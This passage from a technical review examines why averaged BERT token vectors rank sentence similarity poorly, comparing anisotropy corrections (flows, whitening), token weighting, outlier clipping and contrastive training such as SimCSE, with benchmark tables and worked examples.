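averaged over many sentences, where p is the density of a Gaussian distribution centred on the origin with the same variance in every direction. The first term rewards moving the vectors towards the origin. Alone, it would move every sentence to the same point, so the second term rewards maps that stretch the space.

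Suppose each sentence is represented by a single number u, and the flow is z = (u − m)/s. The objective is then −z²/2 − log s plus a constant, which is highest over the data when m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Three sentences at 4, 6 and 8 would move to −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A full flow does something similar in 768 dimensions and can also be nonlinear.

The flow uses no human ratings. It raised the base model's average Spearman score over seven test sets from 63.69 to 69.57, a gain of 5.88 points. The large model gained 8.16 points. Li and colleagues describe their baseline as an average of the last two layers, but according to a footnote in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2021), the code for that baseline averages the first and last layers. This is very plausible, because Huang and colleagues got almost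 the same score by averaging those two layers. If so, the jump from about 47 to 59 on the STS benchmark is not evidence that layer eleven is especially good.

The flow's best scores also depend on the text it was fitted to. Li and colleagues fitted it to all the sentences in each test collection, including the test sentences but not their ratings. This is legitimate for someone searching a fixed collection, but the resulting scores are not a good guide to how the method does on new text. The team also fitted it to about a million sentence pairs from two collections made for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The base model then scored 58.56 on the STS benchmark, slightly below its 59.04 without the flow, and gained only 1.7 points on average over the seven sets. With the same text, the large model rose from 59.56 to 68.09 on the benchmark.

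Simpler corrections recovered most of the gain. In one comparison on the benchmark, Li and colleagues began with the last layer alone:

| Correction to BERT's last-layer averages | STS benchmark |
|---|---|
| None | 47.29 |
| Subtract the mean, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation | 55.46 |
| Remove the strongest direction | 51.79 |
| Remove the ten strongest directions | 60.40 |
| Standardize, then remove the six strongest directions | 63.51 |
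| Flow, fitted on the test collection | 65.62 |

Standardizing the vectors and removing six directions, a number chosen on the validation set, gains 16.2 points without a neural network, compared with the flow's 18.3. Subtracting the mean (second row) centers the vectors on the origin, so their average cosine should be near 0 and the cone is gone by the usual measure, but this step gives less than half of the flow's gain. Most of the rest comes from weakening the few directions in which the sentences differ most.

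### Whitening

Su and colleagues replaced the flow with whitening, which takes a few lines of code. Let μ be the mean of a set of sentence embeddings x, written as rows, and let Σ be their covariance matrix. Any such matrix can be factored as Σ = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary independently (in the sense of being uncorrelated), and Λ lists the variance along each. The whitened embedding is

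x̃ = (x − μ) W, with W = U √(Λ⁻¹)

Whitening subtracts the mean, then divides the coordinate along each direction by the standard deviation there. The new covariance matrix is WᵀΣW, and since UᵀU is the identity, this reduces to √(Λ⁻¹) Λ √(Λ⁻¹), which is also the identity. If the standard deviation is 4 along one direction and 0.5 along another, both become 1, so the second direction's weight relative to the first increases eightfold.

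Whitening is in effect the flow restricted to linear maps. It is the linear map that maximizes the flow's objective, up to a rotation, which doesn't affect cosines.

The table gives scores for the base model. "Other text" is the inference collections in both cases.

| Vectors | STS benchmark | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| First and last layers, no correction | 59.04 | 63.69 |
| Flow, other text | 58.56 | 65.38 |
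| Whitening, other text | 68.19 | 67.63 |
| Flow, test collections | 70.72 | 69.57 |
| Whitening, test collections | 71.34 | 69.21 |

Whitening and the flow do about equally well when fitted on the test sentences. Whitening does clearly better when both are fitted on other text, so a linear correction learned elsewhere carries over to STS sentences, and the flow's failure on the benchmark was a weakness of that particular fit. Su and colleagues also tried keeping only the 256 of 768 directions with the largest variance. The mean score over the seven sets was 67.67 with whitening fitted on other text and 69.91 with it fitted on the test collections, at least as good as with all 768 directions.

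They whiten the vectors because the usual formula for a cosine gives the true angle only if the coordinates refer to perpendicular axes of equal scale. They suspect that BERT's coordinates don't, and they take isotropy as the sign that a set of vectors does have such axes. Their suspicion is consistent with the algebra of the training loss, which leaves the axes largely undetermined. Their use of isotropy as the sign is a guess, which they present as a heuristic. Nothing in the loss implies that a direction in which sentences vary a lot deserves the same weight as one in which they hardly vary.

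The guess worked badly on SICK-R, a test of relatedness. Whitening fitted on the test collection lowered the score from 63.75 to 60.6, and the flow lowered it slightly. Whitening is still used, however. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it to sentence embeddings before comparing them by cosine, to choose training examples for language models.

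### Scores that don't follow the cone

If a narrow cone caused poor scores, sentence embeddings with a lower average cosine should generally rank sentence pairs better. For each of three models, Jiang and colleagues compared an embedding that averages the tokens' static vectors (their entries in the input table, before any layer has processed them) with one that averages the last layer's vectors.

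| Model | Vectors averaged | Average cosine | Mean STS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, uncased | static | 0.825 | 56.02 |
| BERT, uncased | last layer | 0.487 | 52.57 |
| BERT, cased | static | 0.576 | 56.65 |
| BERT, cased | last layer | 0.751 | 56.93 |
| RoBERTa | static | 0.569 | 55.88 |
| RoBERTa | last layer | 0.955 | 53.49 |

In uncased BERT, the twelve layers make the embeddings much less anisotropic but lower their score by three and a half points. Its last layer has both the lowest average cosine and the lowest score of the six rows. RoBERTa behaves as the cone theory predicts, with a higher average cosine and a lower score after the last layer. Across all six rows, Spearman's ρ between average cosine and score is about 0.26, whereas the theory predicts a clearly negative value. Six rows are too few to establish a relationship, but they are enough to rule out a tight one.

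Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno found more cases where lower anisotropy did not go with better embeddings. They measured anisotropy on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences and quality on the STS benchmark. The CLS vector was much less anisotropic than the average of the token vectors, but far worse at STS. When both models received lower-case text, cased BERT was about 50% more anisotropic than uncased BERT and clearly better at STS. They also tested two versions of SimCSE, which is BERT after contrastive training. The version trained on labelled sentence pairs scored best of all the models, but its average cosine was only slightly below that of uncased BERT and far above that of the version trained without labels.

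The CLS comparison is the weakest of these, because training does little to make that vector represent a sentence's meaning, whatever its geometry. The supervised SimCSE result is much harder to reconcile with the cone theory, since the same architecture ranks sentences very well even though its vectors lie in a cone nearly as narrow as BERT's.

Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno conclude that anisotropy isn't harmful if it affects all tokens in the same way, and that methods for correcting it should not bring substantial improvements. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the gains from flows and whitening. They cite *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, 2021), which tested three such methods: the cosine penalty from Gao and colleagues, a penalty that evens out the strength of different directions, and the flow. On the GLUE language-understanding tasks,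 only two of the many combinations of model, method and task did significantly better than the uncorrected model. In BERT, the flow lowered the STS benchmark score from 80.86 to 78.88, a difference within the noise. In English-to-Romanian translation, the penalty on uneven directions made the output vectors almost perfectly isotropic, but BLEU fell from 26.15 to about 22.9.

But Ding and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the task in question. With further training on labelled examples, a network can learn to ignore a shared shift or an unhelpful direction, so it hardly needs a correction. Plain cosine similarity on frozen vectors has no training step in which to learn this. Their experiments are good evidence that the cone doesn't limit what BERT can do after fine-tuning, but almost no evidence about embeddings taken without fine-tuning.

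### A harmless shift and a harmful direction

A small calculation shows how corrections for anisotropy can help even though the average cosine predicts so little. Take sentence vectors of length 1 whose mean is zero. One pair of sentences has similar meanings and a dot product of 0.8, and another pair is unrelated and has a dot product of 0. Now add the same vector to all of them, at right angles to the rest and with squared length 9. Every dot product grows by 9 and every squared length becomes 10, so the cosines are

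(0.8 + 9) / 10 = 0.98 and (0 + 9) / 10 = 0.90

The vectors are now in a narrow cone, with an average cosine of about 0.9. Each cosine c has become (c + 9)/10, which keeps all pairs in the same order, with the similar pair still first. Spearman's ρ is therefore unchanged.

Next, instead of a shared vector, give each sentence one extra coordinate that is +3 for some sentences and −3 for others, for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. If the two similar sentences happen to have opposite signs and the two unrelated ones have the same sign, the cosines are

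(0.8 − 9) / 10 = −0.82 and (0 + 9) / 10 = 0.90

The ranking is reversed, but if half of all sentences have +3 and half have −3, the positive and negative cosines cancel and the average stays near 0. By the usual measure, the harmless set therefore has a severe cone and this one has none.

Subtracting the mean removes the shared vector but does not change the ±3 coordinate, whose mean is already 0. Whitening corrects both. Suppose the original vectors spread evenly over ten dimensions, so that each dimension has a variance of 0.1, while the extra coordinate has a variance of 9. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation multiplies the original dot products by 10 and shrinks the extra coordinate to ±1. The similar pair then has a cosine of (8 − 1)/11, or 0.64, which is again higher than the unrelated pair's cosine of (0 + 1)/11, or 0.09.

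On this reading, flows and whitening help BERT because they shrink a few strong directions that mostly carry something other than meaning. The scores after removing strong directions fit this, as does the weak link between average cosine and STS scores. It also implies that whitening can hurt when the strongest directions do carry meaning, because equalizing the variances weakens them and amplifies the weak ones. This may have happened on SICK-R.

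The calculation assumed vectors of equal length. When lengths differ, the shared shift can change how pairs rank. Suppose one pair has lengths 2 and 0.5 and a cosine of 0.5, so its dot product is 0.5. After adding the same shared vector, its cosine is 9.5/√(13 × 9.25), or 0.87, below the unrelated pair's 0.90. Real sentence averages differ in length, so subtracting the mean can fix some rankings. The 8-point gain from standardizing BERT's last layer may come partly from this and partly from rescaling individual coordinates.

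### How far an isotropic space gets

Whitening makes the space almost perfectly isotropic, so any problems that remain afterward can't be due to the cone. Hämmerl and colleagues compared XLM-R with a multilingual version of Sentence-BERT, which started from XLM-R and was then trained on translated sentences. In one test, the models had to find the English translation of a sentence from each of 36 languages among about a thousand candidates. The STS columns show Pearson correlations (maximum 1) for sentence pairs in which one sentence is in English and the other is in Arabic or Turkish.

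| Model | Average cosine | Translations found | Arabic–English STS | Turkish–English STS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.92 | 50.35% | 0.114 | 0.141 |
| XLM-R, whitened | about 0 | 70.03% | 0.355 | 0.360 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT | 0.35 | 85.17% | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Multilingual Sentence-BERT, whitened | about 0 | 87.35% | 0.745 | 0.748 |

Whitening adds nearly 20 points to XLM-R's translation score, while setting its one dominant coordinate to zero adds fewer than three. But the trained model is more anisotropic than the whitened XLM-R and still scores well above it, and whitening the trained model lowers its STS correlations. The remaining gap is probably larger than it would be in English, because the translation test matches sentences across languages, whose vectors can occupy different regions.

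The pattern in English is similar but milder. Whitening fitted on the test collections raised BERT's mean score over the seven sets by about 5.5 points, to 69.21. It added only about 1.5 points to Sentence-BERT, which had already been trained on labelled sentence pairs, raising its mean from 75.0 to 76.6. Whitened BERT still scores almost six points below unwhitened Sentence-BERT.

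## Which properties of tokens distort the average?

Very common words and punctuation marks distort BERT's sentence averages the most, and a few coordinates with extreme values distort them further. Correcting for both makes the averages perform about as well as GloVe's or slightly better, but they still score about ten points below embeddings from contrastive training.

Flows and whitening weaken the strongest directions in the space, whatever those directions represent. Several teams tried to find out what they represent. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno use the word "bias" for any information in an embedding that is unrelated to the sentence's meaning, such as how common a token is or whether it starts with a capital letter. We call this token bias.

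### Long vectors, short vectors and holes

Li and colleagues grouped BERT's word vectors by how often the words occur in Wikipedia. For each group, they measured the vectors' average length and average distance to their three nearest word vectors.

| Frequency rank of the words | Mean length | Mean distance to three nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 100 to 500 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
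| 500 to 5,000 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Beyond 5,000 | 1.45 | 1.30 |

Common words have short vectors that lie close together, and rare words have long vectors that lie far apart. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves "holes" around the rare words, where a point has no well-defined meaning. The average of a sentence's token vectors lies somewhere between them, so it could land in a hole, and its cosine with another average would then mean little.

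This is an inference from the table. Li and colleagues didn't locate a hole or check whether any sentence embedding falls into one. As in their account of the cone, they measured word vectors, not the last-layer vectors that people average.

There are reasons to doubt the argument. Much of the difference in spacing comes from the difference in length, which cosine similarity ignores. Dividing each distance by the length in the same row gives 0.81, 0.89, 0.95 and 0.90, so relative to their length the rarest words are only slightly more isolated than the most common ones. Holes also don't easily explain why whitening raised BERT's scores about as much as the flow did, since whitening only shifts, rotates and rescales the space and would leave any hole in place.

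The difference in length may even help. In an average of static vectors, a vector that is 1.5 times as long has 1.5 times the weight, and rare words are usually more informative about a sentence than common ones.

### Leaving tokens out

Common words can do harm in a simpler way, by making unrelated sentences look alike. Suppose every token has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and take three sentences:

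- "A man is playing a guitar."
- "A woman is peeling a potato."
- "The guitar player performs."

The sentences about the guitar and the potato share "is", the full stop and two uses of "a", so the cosine between their averages is 6/9, or 0.67. The two sentences about guitars share only "guitar" and the full stop, and their cosine is 0.30. If we leave out "a", "the", "is" and the full stop, the cosines become 0 and 0.33, which correctly ranks the two sentences about guitars as more similar.

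Jiang and colleagues tried this with averages of static vectors, removing one kind of token after another. The scores are means over the seven STS sets.

| Tokens removed | BERT, cased | BERT, uncased | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.93 | 56.02 | 55.88 |
| The 36 most frequent | 60.27 | 59.65 | 65.41 |
| Also word fragments | 64.83 | 62.20 | 64.89 |
| Also capitalised tokens | 65.07 | (not applicable) | 65.06 |
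| Also punctuation | 66.05 | 63.10 | 67.64 |

(The starting score for cased BERT is probably a slip. It is the score of the model's last layer in another of their tables, where the static average gets 56.65.)

RoBERTa gains almost 12 points, and 36 tokens account for most of that gain. Uncased BERT gains the least, but its average still scores above GloVe's 61.32. None of these averages use the network's layers.

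Several details complicate this result. The 36 tokens include "a", "the" and the full stop, but also "woman", "dog" and "playing". Those three can't be among the most common tokens in English, so the counts presumably come from the test sentences, many of which are photo captions. If so, the list is partly fitted to the tests. Because the list already contains the full stop and the comma, the last row shows less than the full effect of punctuation. The row for capitals gives little information, since only SICK mixes upper and lower case, and Jiang and colleagues put its sentences into lower case. SICK is also the only set where the whole procedure didn't help uncased BERT, whose score fell from 58.15 to 57.80.

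The gains aren't larger for models whose token vectors lie in a narrower cone. RoBERTa gains more than uncased BERT, although the average cosine between two static token vectors is 0.02 in RoBERTa and 0.44 in uncased BERT. When Jiang and colleagues plotted each model's vectors in two dimensions, frequent and rare tokens occupied different regions in all three models, as did whole words and word fragments.

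Part of this bias seems to come from using the same table to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Jiang and colleagues trained two small-scale versions of BERT for 125,000 steps, one with a shared table and one with separate tables. Averages from the shared table scored 45.68, compared with 49.41 for the separate input table and 43.33 for the separate output table. All three scores are low, but their order fits Gao and colleagues' account, in which the softmax at the output pushes rare words' vectors together.

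### Leaving tokens out after the last layer

Most people average contextual vectors rather than static ones, and deleting words from BERT's input would make the sentences ungrammatical. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno therefore ran whole sentences through the network and dropped some token vectors just before averaging. They tested dropping stopwords (function words such as "the" and "of"), punctuation, word fragments and the two special markers, layer by layer, on the STS benchmark.

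Dropping stopwords or punctuation improved uncased BERT, while dropping word fragments made the scores slightly worse. Dropping all of these together still helped a good deal in the upper layers. The tokenizer splits "tofu" into two pieces that mean nothing separately, but the layers combine them, so the pieces' output vectors may hold the meaning of the whole word. Static vectors haven't passed through those layers. This may be why removing fragments improved Jiang and colleagues' BERT averages, although it doesn't explain why RoBERTa's score fell by half a point.

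Capital letters matter more than the table of removals suggests. When Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno converted the text to lower case, cased BERT did much better on the benchmark, even though it was trained on text with capitals. The average cosine between sentences stayed roughly the same.

Even with all these tokens removed, BERT performed far worse than SimCSE. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno take this as a sign of other, unidentified biases. That is possible, but the averages could instead lack something that contrastive training adds, or hold it in a form that cosine similarity doesn't capture.

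These experiments also can't show whether frequency has distorted the vectors. Stopwords carry little information about a sentence's topic, so leaving them out could help even if their vectors were undistorted. In the guitar example, the vectors had no bias.

### Weighting tokens by attention

Deleting tokens is crude and may remove most of a short sentence's content. *Ditto* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps every token but gives the informative ones more weight, using weights taken from BERT itself.

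Each layer of the base model has 12 attention heads. A head computes a table A with one row and one column per token, where A_ij is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, and each row sums to 1. The entries on the diagonal, A_ii, measure how much each token attends to itself. In some heads, these are large for words like "social media" and small for words like "the". The sentence embedding is

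s = ½ Σ_i A_ii (e_i + t_i)

where e_i is the vector of token i before the first layer and t_i is its vector after the last. If "guitar" gives itself an attention of 0.4 and "the" gives itself 0.1, "guitar" counts four times as much. The weights needn't sum to 1, because the cosine ignores the length of s.

The method needs some human ratings, although Chen and colleagues describe it as free of learning. They tested all 144 of BERT's heads on the 1,500 rated pairs in the STS benchmark's development set, and the best was in the first layer. Three other good heads gave test averages between 60.65 and 65.00, so the choice of head matters somewhat.

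Chen and colleagues also tried weights that don't come from a neural network. TF-IDF, a measure from the 1970s, multiplies a word's count in a text by the logarithm of how rare the word is across texts. A word that occurs in every sentence gets a weight of 0, and one that occurs once, in one sentence out of 1,000, gets log 1,000, or 6.9. They counted the words in a million Wikipedia sentences.

| Vectors averaged | STS benchmark | Mean of seven sets |
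|---|---|---|
| BERT, last layer | 47.29 | 52.57 |
| BERT, last layer, Ditto weights | 58.88 | 59.07 |
| BERT, input and last layer | 53.87 | 56.70 |
| BERT, input and last layer, Ditto weights | 66.76 | 64.77 |
| BERT, input and last layer, TF-IDF weights | 66.99 | 65.45 |
| GloVe | 58.02 | 61.32 |
| SimCSE, trained without labels | 76.85 | 76.25 |

(The means can't be compared with those of Li and colleagues, because papers score the yearly tests differently. The plain last-layer average gets 47.29 on the benchmark in both papers, but on STS 2012 it gets 49.07 in one and 30.87 in the other.)

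Weights from simple word counts work as well as weights from attention. Ditto's weights, taken from the diagonal of a chosen attention head, have a correlation of about 0.64 with TF-IDF, so Ditto probably helps because it gives common words less weight. That doesn't depend on anything specific to BERT, and Ditto also raised RoBERTa's mean from 56.57 to 61.96 and that of ELECTRA, a model trained to spot replaced words, from 36.28 to 52.00.

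Sentence-BERT's score barely rose, from 84.94 to 85.11. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that its further training had already changed how much influence different words have. They hid one token, then a second one as well, and measured how far the vector at the first token moved. In Sentence-BERT, the words that moved it most tended to have high TF-IDF weights, with a Spearman correlation of 70. The correlation was 57 for BERT and 22 for ELECTRA, and the models' STS scores fall in the same order. Three models aren't many, but the pattern is what one would expect if plain BERT gives uninformative words too much influence.

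### Coordinates with extreme values

BERT's vectors also have a bias that isn't specific to any one kind of word. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, ran film reviews and Quora questions through BERT and collected 3.7 million token vectors. In 96.6% of them, the smallest of the 768 numbers was in coordinate 557. In RoBERTa, the largest number was always in coordinate 588. Researchers call such coordinates outlier dimensions.

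A coordinate like this can control the cosine. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine between random tokens into the contributions of single coordinates. In BERT's eleventh layer, one coordinate supplied 88% of the average cosine. When that coordinate was deleted, the recomputed cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the originals, so which tokens counted as similar had depended almost entirely on one number out of 768. The recomputed cosines explained 21% of the variance in the last layer and 98.7% for GloVe. The outlier's value varies between tokens, so it reorders the cosines and is not a harmless shared shift.

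Researchers disagree about where the outliers come from. Luo and colleagues trace them to BERT's position vectors. The vector for the first position, which always holds the CLS token, has an extreme value in coordinate 557. Layer normalization uses the same learned factors at every position, and the factor for coordinate 557 is unusually large, which could spread the extreme value to all tokens.

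To test this, Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and the outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. But the model without them can't use word order and is a much worse language model, with a perplexity of 354 against 4.3, so the outliers could be absent for some other reason.

Hämmerl and colleagues note that other work had not confirmed the position account, and they cite a 2022 study that attributes outliers to token frequency. Timkey and van Schijndel's results fit both views, because the outliers they found respond most strongly to the first position and to the full stop, one of the most common tokens.

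Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, leave the origin open but show that the network depends on these coordinates. They looked for coordinates where the learned factor and offset in layer normalization both lie far from the average, and found two in the base model. Setting those factors and offsets to zero in every layer changes 48 numbers out of 110 million, and raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to randomly chosen coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In a smaller BERT that they trained themselves, the outliers began to emerge after about 50,000 steps, around the time the loss started to fall. So masked-word training seems to produce and use something that spoils the cosine. (The two coordinates are 308 and 381, not 557. Kovaleva and colleagues found that even two published copies of the base model have their outliers in different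 places.)

### What clipping gains

Clipping sets the outlier coordinates to zero after the network has run, so it doesn't disturb the predictions in earlier layers. Luo and colleagues clipped the token vectors, averaged them and compared the results with GloVe. They report scores from the best layer for each test set, which slightly inflates the results for BERT and RoBERTa, both before and after clipping.

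| Test set | GloVe | BERT | BERT, clipped | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS 2012 | 55.14 | 48.00 | 50.40 | 40.00 | 43.44 |
| STS 2013 | 70.66 | 61.19 | 61.44 | 58.33 | 59.72 |
| STS 2014 | 59.73 | 50.10 | 54.52 | 49.79 | 51.92 |
| STS 2015 | 68.25 | 61.15 | 67.00 | 64.39 | 66.15 |
| STS 2016 | 63.66 | 62.38 | 64.18 | 64.82 | 67.14 |
| STS benchmark | 58.02 | 58.61 | 63.06 | 56.60 | 60.61 |
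| SICK-R | 53.76 | 60.78 | 61.74 | 64.68 | 64.82 |

Clipping improves scores on every set, by 2.9 points on average for BERT and 2.2 for RoBERTa. In Luo and colleagues' results, GloVe still beats both clipped models on the 2012 to 2015 tests, but both beat GloVe on the 2016 test, although the paper concludes that GloVe wins on all five.

The gain is modest compared with the gain from weighting the tokens. A similar step had a larger effect in XLM-R. When Hämmerl and colleagues set the 18 largest coordinates to zero, the model found 60.09% of the translations, about ten points more than before but 25 points fewer than the multilingual Sentence-BERT.

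Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardizing the coordinates improved agreement with human ratings in almost every layer of the four models they tested. But those ratings were for pairs of words, and each word was represented by an average over 200 to 500 sentences. Li and colleagues provide better evidence for sentence embeddings. They gained eight points on the STS benchmark by standardizing BERT's last-layer averages.

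Outliers interfere with comparisons between vectors more than they destroy information. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on sentence averages to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and BERT's accuracy was 85.9% without clipping the outliers and 85.4% with clipping.

### How much of the gap is token bias?

On the STS benchmark, Ditto's weights alone raise BERT's last layer from 47.29 to 58.88, just past GloVe. Over the seven sets, they close 6.5 points of the 8.75-point gap between BERT and GloVe. Token bias may therefore explain most of BERT's poor result from 2019.

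However, the comparison isn't fair to GloVe, whose average includes every "the" and comma at full weight. Static word vectors have frequency bias too. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which the strongest directions among these vectors followed word frequency, and removing those directions improved similarity scores. If GloVe also gained several points from better weights, it would regain much of its lead over BERT's last layer. Token bias is therefore a good explanation of why BERT's plain averages score so low, but a weaker explanation of why they score lower than GloVe's.

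We also can't add up the gains from the different corrections. On the scoring that Chen and colleagues use, uncased BERT scores 63.10 with tokens removed from the static average, 65.45 with TF-IDF weights, and 66.28 with whitening fitted on other text. These methods probably score similarly because they weaken much the same distortion. SimCSE trained without labels still scores about ten points higher.

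Newer encoders may have less frequency bias. Bernas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak frequency effect in EuroBERT, a 2025 model. It learns with half of its tokens hidden, far more than BERT, and its developers balanced the training text across languages, which may keep the common words of any one language from dominating. But Bernas and colleagues measured how word vectors move, and a weaker frequency effect doesn't guarantee that EuroBERT's sentence averages match human ratings any better.

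## What does contrastive training supply that masked prediction does not?

Contrastive training mainly supplies a loss on the sentence vectors, usually on the same cosine that people later use to compare them. In its simplest form, it adds very little knowledge of what sentences mean. SimCSE is a BERT model trained contrastively on unlabelled sentences paired with themselves, and it scores about ten points higher than whitening and token weighting.

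### The contrastive loss and its optimum

Contrastive training uses pairs of matching texts. At each step the network embeds a batch of N pairs, and for each text it has to pick the right partner out of the N candidates. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is for text i

−log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j⁺)/τ) ]

where h_i is the text's embedding, h_i⁺ is its partner's, and the sum runs over all the partners in the batch. The temperature τ is a small constant, often about 0.05, that magnifies differences between cosines. This is the softmax with which BERT scores words, but the candidates are sentences. Suppose the right partner has a cosine of 0.8 and two other candidates have 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing by 0.05 gives scores of 16, 12 and 10, so the partner gets a probability of 0.98. With a τ of 1 it would get only 0.39.

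We can work out which cosines make this loss as small as possible. For a text x, one candidate is the true partner, drawn from p(y | x), and the others are random texts drawn from p(y). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a candidate y is the partner is proportional to p(y | x)/p(y). The loss is lowest when the softmax gives exactly these chances, which requires

cos(h_x, h_y)/τ = log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ] + c(x) = PMI(x, y) + c(x)

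*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) gives the result in this form, with a term c(x) that can differ between texts. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) analyzes a loss that also trains the model to find x from y, and there the term is the same constant for all texts. The term must also be constant for sentence embeddings if one network embeds both halves of a pair, because swapping x and y changes neither the cosine nor the PMI. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same optimum for another contrastive loss, in which the model judges single pairs as real or random.

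If a candidate is 20 times as likely as usual to be the partner, its PMI is log 20, or about 3.0, and an ordinary candidate has a PMI of 0. With a τ of 0.05, the optimal cosines for the two differ by 0.05 × 3.0, or 0.15.

Masked-word training gave a similar equation, h_c · w_x ≈ PMI(x, c) + log p(x) + λ_c, but it related a context to a word. In contrastive training, both vectors represent whole sentences, and an STS test ranks sentence pairs by the cosine of these vectors. The contrastive equation has no frequency term because the random candidates are drawn from p(y), as word2vec's random neighbours were. Contrastive training also removes the freedom to stretch the space, because stretching it changes the cosines in the loss.

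No network can reach the optimum exactly, because the PMI of two texts that never form a pair is minus infinity, while a cosine divided by 0.05 lies between −20 and 20. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) argues that this mismatch strongly suggests good representations don't depend on learning PMI, and adds that closer estimates of mutual information don't seem to improve them. The equation still gives the direction of training, but what the cosines measure depends on which texts are paired.

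### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, analyse the same loss without PMI. For vectors of length 1 and a very large number of random candidates, it approaches

−(1/τ) E[h · h⁺] + E[ log E exp(h · h⁻/τ) ]

where E is an average and h⁻ is the embedding of a random text. The first term falls as partners move together, and the second falls as random texts move apart. Wang and Isola measure the two effects separately:

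alignment = E ‖h − h⁺‖²

uniformity = log E exp(−2 ‖h − h′‖²)

where h and h′ are two random texts. Lower is better for both. The squared distance between unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos, so partners with a cosine of 0.9 have an alignment of 0.2. Uniformity is 0 if all embeddings coincide and −4 if they are all at right angles.

Uniformity can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the average cosine. In the earlier example with an extra coordinate of +3 or −3, unrelated sentences have a cosine of 0.9 or −0.9 equally often, so the average is 0. The uniformity is about −1.1, far from −4, because the exponential gives most of the weight to pairs that are close together.

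*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) measured both quantities for a range of models, using sentence pairs that people had rated above 4 for similarity as the partners. BERT's averaged token vectors had good alignment but poor uniformity. Flows and whitening greatly improved uniformity but made alignment worse, while SimCSE improved uniformity and kept alignment good. However, BERT's good alignment is partly due to the narrow cone, since any two vectors in it are close.

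They also offer a proof that the loss weakens the strongest direction in the space. If the cosines in an m-by-m table comparing m sentences are all positive, their sum is an upper bound on the table's largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the strongest direction, and training lowers this sum. But the bound is too loose to show much, because the largest eigenvalue can't exceed the sum of the diagonal, which is m, and with positive cosines the full sum is always greater than m. Their measurements, in which the trained vectors do spread more evenly over directions, are better evidence.

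### Labelled pairs and Sentence-BERT

Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on about a million sentence pairs from two natural language inference datasets. For each given sentence, annotators had written one that must then be true, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. The model averages the token vectors of each sentence in a pair to get u and v, and a small classifier, trained together with BERT, predicts the relation from u, v and the coordinate-by-coordinate absolute difference |u − v|.

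This loss acts directly on the sentence vectors, which masked-word training never does. It doesn't compute a cosine, and the classifier's weights could even compensate if the coordinates were stretched, as the prediction head can in BERT. Yet Sentence-BERT averages 74.89 over the seven STS sets when scored by the cosine between u and v, so a loss can produce useful cosines without computing them.

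Sentence-BERT's labels also carry knowledge about meaning, so its success can't show which of the two mattered more.

### The same sentence twice

Unsupervised SimCSE needs no labels. It relies on dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random 10% of the numbers inside BERT to zero on each pass. Passing the same sentence through the network twice therefore produces two slightly different vectors. Gao, Yao and Chen treat these as a matching pair and the other sentences in a batch of 64 as mismatches. They trained BERT this way on a million random sentences from Wikipedia. The last two rows below use labelled inference pairs.

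| Embedding | STS benchmark | Mean of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first and last layers | 53.87 | 56.70 |
| BERT, whitened | 68.24 | 66.28 |
| SimCSE, unsupervised | 76.85 | 76.25 |
| Sentence-BERT | 77.03 | 74.89 |
| SimCSE, supervised | 84.25 | 81.57 |

Unsupervised SimCSE scores almost 20 points higher than plain averaging. Its small lead over Sentence-BERT is probably due to chance. *MCSE* (2022), which extends the method to images, reports 74.9 for unsupervised SimCSE over several random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

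The choice of vector hardly matters once the contrastive loss acts on it. SimCSE uses the CLS vector as its embedding, which scored 16.50 on the benchmark before any further training. On the development set, supervised SimCSE scores 86.2 with the CLS vector and 86.1 with an average of the first and last layers.

The PMI equation can't explain this result. In SimCSE's training data, each sentence is paired only with itself. Its PMI with itself is the logarithm of a million, or 13.8, and its PMI with every other sentence is minus infinity. A model that matched these values would score a paraphrase no higher than an unrelated sentence, so whatever makes SimCSE good at STS must already have been in BERT.

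Changing the dropout rate gives some idea of what the pairs do. These are Spearman correlations on the benchmark's development set:

| Dropout | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.1 |
| 1% | 72.6 |
| 5% | 81.1 |
| 10% | 82.5 |
| 20% | 80.5 |
| 50% | 71.0 |
| 10%, same mask for both copies | 43.6 |

Without dropout, the two copies of a sentence get identical embeddings and their cosine is always 1, so training can only push different sentences apart. That alone reaches 71.1. Using dropout to make the copies differ adds another 11 points. In Gao, Yao and Chen's measurements, it does this by keeping alignment steady, which otherwise gets much worse as the sentences spread out.

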